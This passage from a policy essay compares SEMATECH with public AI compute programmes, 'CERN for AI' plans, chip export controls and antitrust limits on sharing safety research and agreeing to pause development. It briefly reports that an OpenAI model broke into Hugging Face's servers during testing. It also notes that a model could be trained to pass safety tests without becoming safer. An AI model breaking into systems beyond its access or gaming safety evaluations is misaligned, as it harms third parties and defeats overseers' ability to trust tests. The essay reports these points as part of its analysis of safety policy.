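The most direct example of public AI compute is the National AI Research Resource. NSF started it as a pilot in 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of technology companies. It gives researchers and students time on government supercomputers, along with cloud computing, data and models that companies donate. In 2023, a federal task force had recommended a much larger version, at $2.6 billion over six years. The argument for the resource, that most universities cannot afford the computing that modern AI research needs, does not depend on SEMATECH.

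NSF also pays for models. It is giving $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 will train fully open models on scientific data and literature. Researchers can use the models to write code, analyse results and look for new materials. NSF says powerful models now cost more to build than university laboratories can afford.

The split between public and private money is almost the same as SEMATECH's, but SEMATECH's private money came from 14 competitors that would use the results. In this project it comes from one company, Nvidia, which sells the processors on which most researchers run their models. Nvidia may well gain if more scientists use AI, but the project does not call for rival AI companies to work together.

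The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is broader. Led by the Department of Energy, it connects the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific data with universities and companies. It is supposed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In August the Department of Energy (2026) added a programme of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the company Arcee as its first industry partner. Outside groups can offer training data, software, tests and expert reviewers, and new application deadlines should follow every three months. Selected contributors get early access to evaluate the models, and credit when the models are released. The department supplies laboratories and computing facilities, but it announced the model programme without a budget.

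NSF and the Energy Department do not mention SEMATECH in announcing these programmes, and they don't need to, because the programmes treat AI mainly as a tool for scientists, whereas SEMATECH tried to improve an industry's factories. The Energy Department's call for shared tests and data somewhat resembles SEMATECH, but the government decides what to accept, while at SEMATECH the members did.

### A CERN for AI

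People who want a large public institution for AI more often compare it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, than to SEMATECH. European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Member states share the cost according to national income, and scientists publish the results. A "CERN for AI" would give researchers from many countries a centre with enough computing power to study or build advanced models.

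SEMATECH brought together companies that already had factories and were wasting effort by working separately, while CERN brought together governments that lacked a facility. CERN is the better comparison for academic AI researchers, who mainly lack compute. It fits frontier AI companies less well because an advanced AI model is a valuable product as soon as it is finished, whereas particle physics has few immediate commercial uses, so countries lose little by sharing the results.

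Politicians have since used the term more loosely. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a planned €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres to CERN, though the data centres would be public-private partnerships open to companies as well as scientists.

In a 2025 paper on institutions for frontier AI, the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a public-private partnership, led by the United States and its allies, to carry out frontier training runs, the enormous computations that produce the most capable models. Access to advanced chips through the partnership would give countries a strong reason to join. Belfield thinks such a project could be more legitimate and more secure than one led by a single state or by large technology companies.

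Companies and governments would jointly fund Belfield's partnership, as they did SEMATECH, but the partnership would make the product itself, while SEMATECH stopped at shared research. The companies would have to agree on who may use the finished model, who earns money from it and who decides when to release it. SEMATECH offers little guidance here. It is also a poor precedent for an international alliance because it excluded foreign companies for most of the time it received public funding.

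### How much would SEMATECH's budget buy now?

Consumer prices are about 2.5 times their 1990 level, so SEMATECH's $200 million a year would be about $500 million in 2026 dollars. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, an October 2026 Fortune article, gives the capital spending plans of four large technology companies for this year.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
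| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | About $740 billion |

Spending $740 billion a year works out to about $84 million an hour, so SEMATECH's annual budget would cover about six hours. Not all of the spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but if only half were, the budget would still cover only about twelve hours of it.

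SEMATECH was much larger relative to its industry. Irwin and Klenow's figures imply that American chip companies spent about $3.3 billion a year on research in the early 1990s, so the consortium's budget was about 6 percent of that. Six percent of $740 billion is $44 billion. This comparison is rough because it applies a share of research spending to capital spending, but a public programme would need tens of billions of dollars a year to reach a similar share of frontier compute.

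The money also went further at SEMATECH because it paid for designs. When the consortium helped a toolmaker improve a machine, every chipmaker that bought the machine benefited. The chipmakers paid for the machines, so SEMATECH's projects with toolmakers could influence far larger purchases. With compute, by contrast, two research groups cannot use the same processor at full capacity at the same time, and a training run that needs twice the computation costs roughly twice as much. Processors also lose much of their value within a few years and then have to be replaced.

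Suppose an AI processor costs $50,000, a round number for illustration that includes its share of the building, network and power equipment. Then $500 million buys 10,000 processors, with nothing left for electricity or staff. That many would be very useful to a university but would add little for a frontier company, which may use hundreds of thousands.

But $500 million a year is still a lot of money for research. It is slightly more than the federal task force wanted for the National AI Research Resource, about $430 million a year, and more than three times the whole budget of Ai2's open-model project. It would pay for several projects the size of xLight's or Extropic's. It could also pay for datasets, tests of AI models and production lines where startups could try out new chips.

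Research on efficiency could have the largest effect. A new method that let the four companies do the same work with 1 percent less equipment would save them about $7 billion a year, nearly 15 times the consortium's budget. But the companies already have a strong incentive to look for such methods and keep them secret. Public money would do more if it went to work that no single company can profit from, such as tests that all of them can use, or hardware that is still too speculative for any of them to buy.

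## Would SEMATECH-style policy make AI safer?

There are two separate arguments that SEMATECH-style policy would make AI safer. The first is that if the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, they can ensure that companies and governments develop AI safely. The second is that AI companies could share safety research as SEMATECH's members shared manufacturing research. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other, because chip subsidies do not get rival AI companies to share safety research, and researchers could share it without them.

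### Chip control as a safety policy

Khan argued in his 2021 brief that if democracies controlled the production of advanced chips, they could make sure that technologies relying on those chips were built and used safely, ethically and for the world's benefit. He was thinking mainly of AI, and his claim depends on several assumptions.

Training a leading AI model from scratch still generally requires advanced chips, but distillation offers a partial way around this. A developer puts huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. It still needs chips, but it can skip some of the expensive research. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane in Just Security, cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by AI companies. He said that American models once led foreign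 ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months.

The United States and its allies must also keep their control of chips. To do so, they need to keep the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperating, catch smugglers and stay ahead of China's own toolmakers. Many in Congress think the current rules are too weak. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) circulated a news report that the Senate's annual defence bill was likely to include three bills restricting China's access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Control of chips is the only part of the argument that SEMATECH's record bears on, because the consortium's purpose was to keep American chipmaking strong.

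Governments then have to recognise dangerous uses and block them. Khan's examples were military AI, code-breaking and other cryptography, the design of nuclear weapons, and surveillance. But the same chip can serve an ordinary business, so an exporter would have to know what the customer will do with it after delivery. His examples are things a government might do deliberately, and they leave out accidents, such as an ordinary company losing control of a model it has trained. Under Khan's plan, that company could keep buying chips.

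The largest gap in export controls is domestic, because they give the American government power over Chinese buyers but none over how American companies train their models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI is an American company with access to the best chips, and that did not prevent the accident. Chip controls can give companies time for safety work, but another policy has to make sure they do it.

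### Would it speed AI up?

Some AI leaders now want their industry to slow down, whereas SEMATECH existed to speed one up. In his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A consortium run by its members, as SEMATECH was, would be an odd choice to oversee such rules.

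A chip subsidy might do harm by making compute cheaper, so that dangerous models arrive sooner. Khan argues that the world needs about the same number of chips wherever firms make them. If so, subsidising an American factory would mostly move production. That is a reasonable reply for factories but less convincing for research like SEMATECH's, which lowers the cost of making a chip. The largest technology companies would probably spend much of the saving on more compute. One modest programme would have a small effect on the pace of AI compared with the companies' own spending, but the effect would grow with the programme's success.

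Rivalry may also make developers less careful. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes a race in which the first to build very advanced AI gains so much wealth and power that every developer has a reason to neglect safety. A chip policy that openly aims to hold China back could make such a race more hostile.

Defenders of the policy can reply that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Anthropic has similarly warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and the current lead is short. If it is 4 to 6 months, a single 90-day wait would use up half to three-quarters of it. The wait would use up less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because holding back a model would then delay them too. According to Just Security, Khan, now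 at the Institute for Progress, is preparing a report on whether limited releases could rebuild part of the lead.

### Sharing safety research

SEMATECH is a better precedent for cooperation on safety. Its engineers found that their employers were guarding much the same secrets, and safety researchers at rival AI companies may well find the same. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes going further, with common tests, reports of accidents and near misses, and shared compute for safety work.

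Irwin and Klenow thought that SEMATECH members used the consortium's research to replace some of their own, which saved them money. If AI companies did the same with safety research, the total amount could fall, so a safety consortium might need to require members to keep up their own spending.

The legal obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

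The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) makes joint research less risky. It began as the 1984 law that was already in force when chipmakers founded SEMATECH, and it works as follows:

1. The companies sign a contract for a joint venture. It can cover experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. It cannot cover dividing up markets, restricting what members sell, or exchanging prices and costs that the research does not require.
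2. If someone sues over the venture, the court must use the rule of reason.
3. The companies can also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If they later lose a case, they pay only the actual damages instead of three times the amount. For a harm of $100 million, they would owe $100 million, not $300 million.
4. If the companies win, they may be able to recover their legal fees.

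In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead thinks designing tests together and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify under the Act. He also thinks most safety cooperation would survive a court challenge without it. But company lawyers may still advise against cooperating, because a long case is expensive even for the winner. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models.

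Hua and Belfield examine 14 kinds of cooperation under European Union law, which can apply to American companies because they do business in Europe. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU automatically exempts some joint research, but if the research improves an existing technology, the partners' combined market share cannot exceed 25 percent. A leading AI developer and its partner might well exceed that limit. Hua and Belfield advise companies to start cooperating early, leave enough competitors outside the arrangement, and move staff into safety research instead of closing a rival project.

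Felstead does not mention SEMATECH, and Hua and Belfield do not use it in their case for cooperation. The example would have been especially useful to Felstead, who wants to extend the law that protected research like SEMATECH's.

### Is the NCRPA too slow?

Schnabel and Crane doubt that the NCRPA is much use for AI. In Just Security, they argue that researchers who discover a danger may need to call their counterparts at another company immediately, without waiting for lawyers to draft a contract. The notification process generally requires a contract. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a plan, but an answer often takes months. Schnabel and Crane have a stake, since they developed an earlier proposal for new legislation and their institute supports the bill now in Congress.

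This objection is strong for emergencies between companies that have no existing arrangement, but weaker for a standing consortium. SEMATECH's engineers did not need a new contract for every conversation, and AI companies could likewise sign one agreement covering a long list of tests and types of incident. The list would be hard to write because the most important dangers may be ones nobody has thought of.

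The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed in 2023, already provides a standing organisation. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The forum funds outside safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement among members, though few details are public. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to help detect distillation. But Meserole testified that antitrust worries had made members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members. Felstead sees direct work between companies as a better route to the hands-on technical cooperation that was the strength of SEMATECH's system of engineers on loan.

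Official guidance might reassure the lawyers. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new ones. Under the old guidelines, the agencies generally presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its participants had no more than 20 percent of the market. ICLE wants the agencies to restore that threshold and add one of 25 percent for research.

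Felstead doubts that a market-share test would help the leading AI companies. Such a test probably would not have helped SEMATECH either, since the consortium's members owned about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. It would be more useful for the antitrust agencies to state that they will judge joint safety testing under the rule of reason, though private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue.

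### Blind benchmarking for safety tests

SEMATECH's blind benchmarking, in which members compared factory figures with the names removed, looks like the easiest of its routines to copy. Suppose five AI companies each make the same 1,000 attempts to get their own model to help with a biological weapon. The safeguards fail 2, 5, 9, 31 and 40 times, and a neutral body shares the five numbers without names. The company with 31 failures learns that three rivals do much better, the best by a factor of about 15. Its safety team can cite that when asking for more staff, and no company has had to explain how its safeguards work. The exchange involves no prices or sales plans, so with a suitable contract it would probably qualify under the NCRPA.

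Other parts of SEMATECH's method would not transfer so well to AI safety. Safety failures are harder to compare than factory yields because their number depends on who writes the attempts to cause them and what counts as a failure, so the companies would first need a common test. SEMATECH's members agreed on common tests for equipment. But an AI company could train its model to do well on a safety test without making it safer in other situations, whereas a chipmaker gains nothing from a good yield figure if its chips don't work.

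It would also be harder to keep the results anonymous. Each of SEMATECH's 14 founding members saw 13 other sets of figures, but here each company would see only four and could compare them with what its rivals had already published. Results for unreleased models might also reveal that a launch is near. The neutral body could hold those results back until the models were public, but the companies would then lose the chance to fix problems before release.

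The SEMATECH member that discovered it was paying too much for electricity saved money by fixing the problem. An AI company that discovered its safeguards were weak would have less reason to act, because fixing them might delay a product and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Anonymity would also be dangerous for the worst failures, since the government needs to know which model it is if one gives real help with a weapon. Blind benchmarking could work for routine comparisons, but companies would need a separate way to report serious incidents by name.

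### Agreeing to slow down

Joint testing leaves each company free to sell what it likes, but an agreement to pause development limits what companies produce. American courts usually treat such limits between competitors as illegal *per se*. The NCRPA does not change this, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Felstead has proposed amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

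The legal risk depends on the design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has investigated and dealt with the danger. Felstead assesses their four versions of the scheme.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk in the United States |
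|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies promise one another to stop after a failed test | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor that it will stop when any company's model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for obeying it |

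The voluntary version is the safest legally but probably the least effective, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that firm commitments and compliance checks would make a pause more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they needed a ban on competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. A company that relied on such sympathy would run a large risk of triple damages.

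In September 2026, Amodei called for antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace of AI development (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Later that month, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers.

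Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, and a bipartisan pair introduced it in the House the same day. The bill would give companies a defence for sharing information and helping one another with listed dangers, including weapons development, theft or distillation by hostile countries, and loss of control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay training or release without waiting for approval, if they first told the Justice Department about the danger and the planned restriction.

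If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The government could still ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the dangers overall. But the public would not see the notices, so customers might find it hard to tell a safety delay from ordinary collusion.

The bill has made little visible progress. Both versions went to Judiciary committees, and in late August PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, still listed the Senate version as introduced. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also, at one point, secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

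An antitrust exemption has become politically harder to win since Amodei's call. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulation. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

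Companies would not need an exemption if the law itself required the delay, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposals would move in that direction by giving the government power to block risky training. SEMATECH offers little guidance here because its members joined by choice and could leave when they disliked its direction, as Micron and LSI Logic did, while a pause would need to hold even when a member most wanted to leave.
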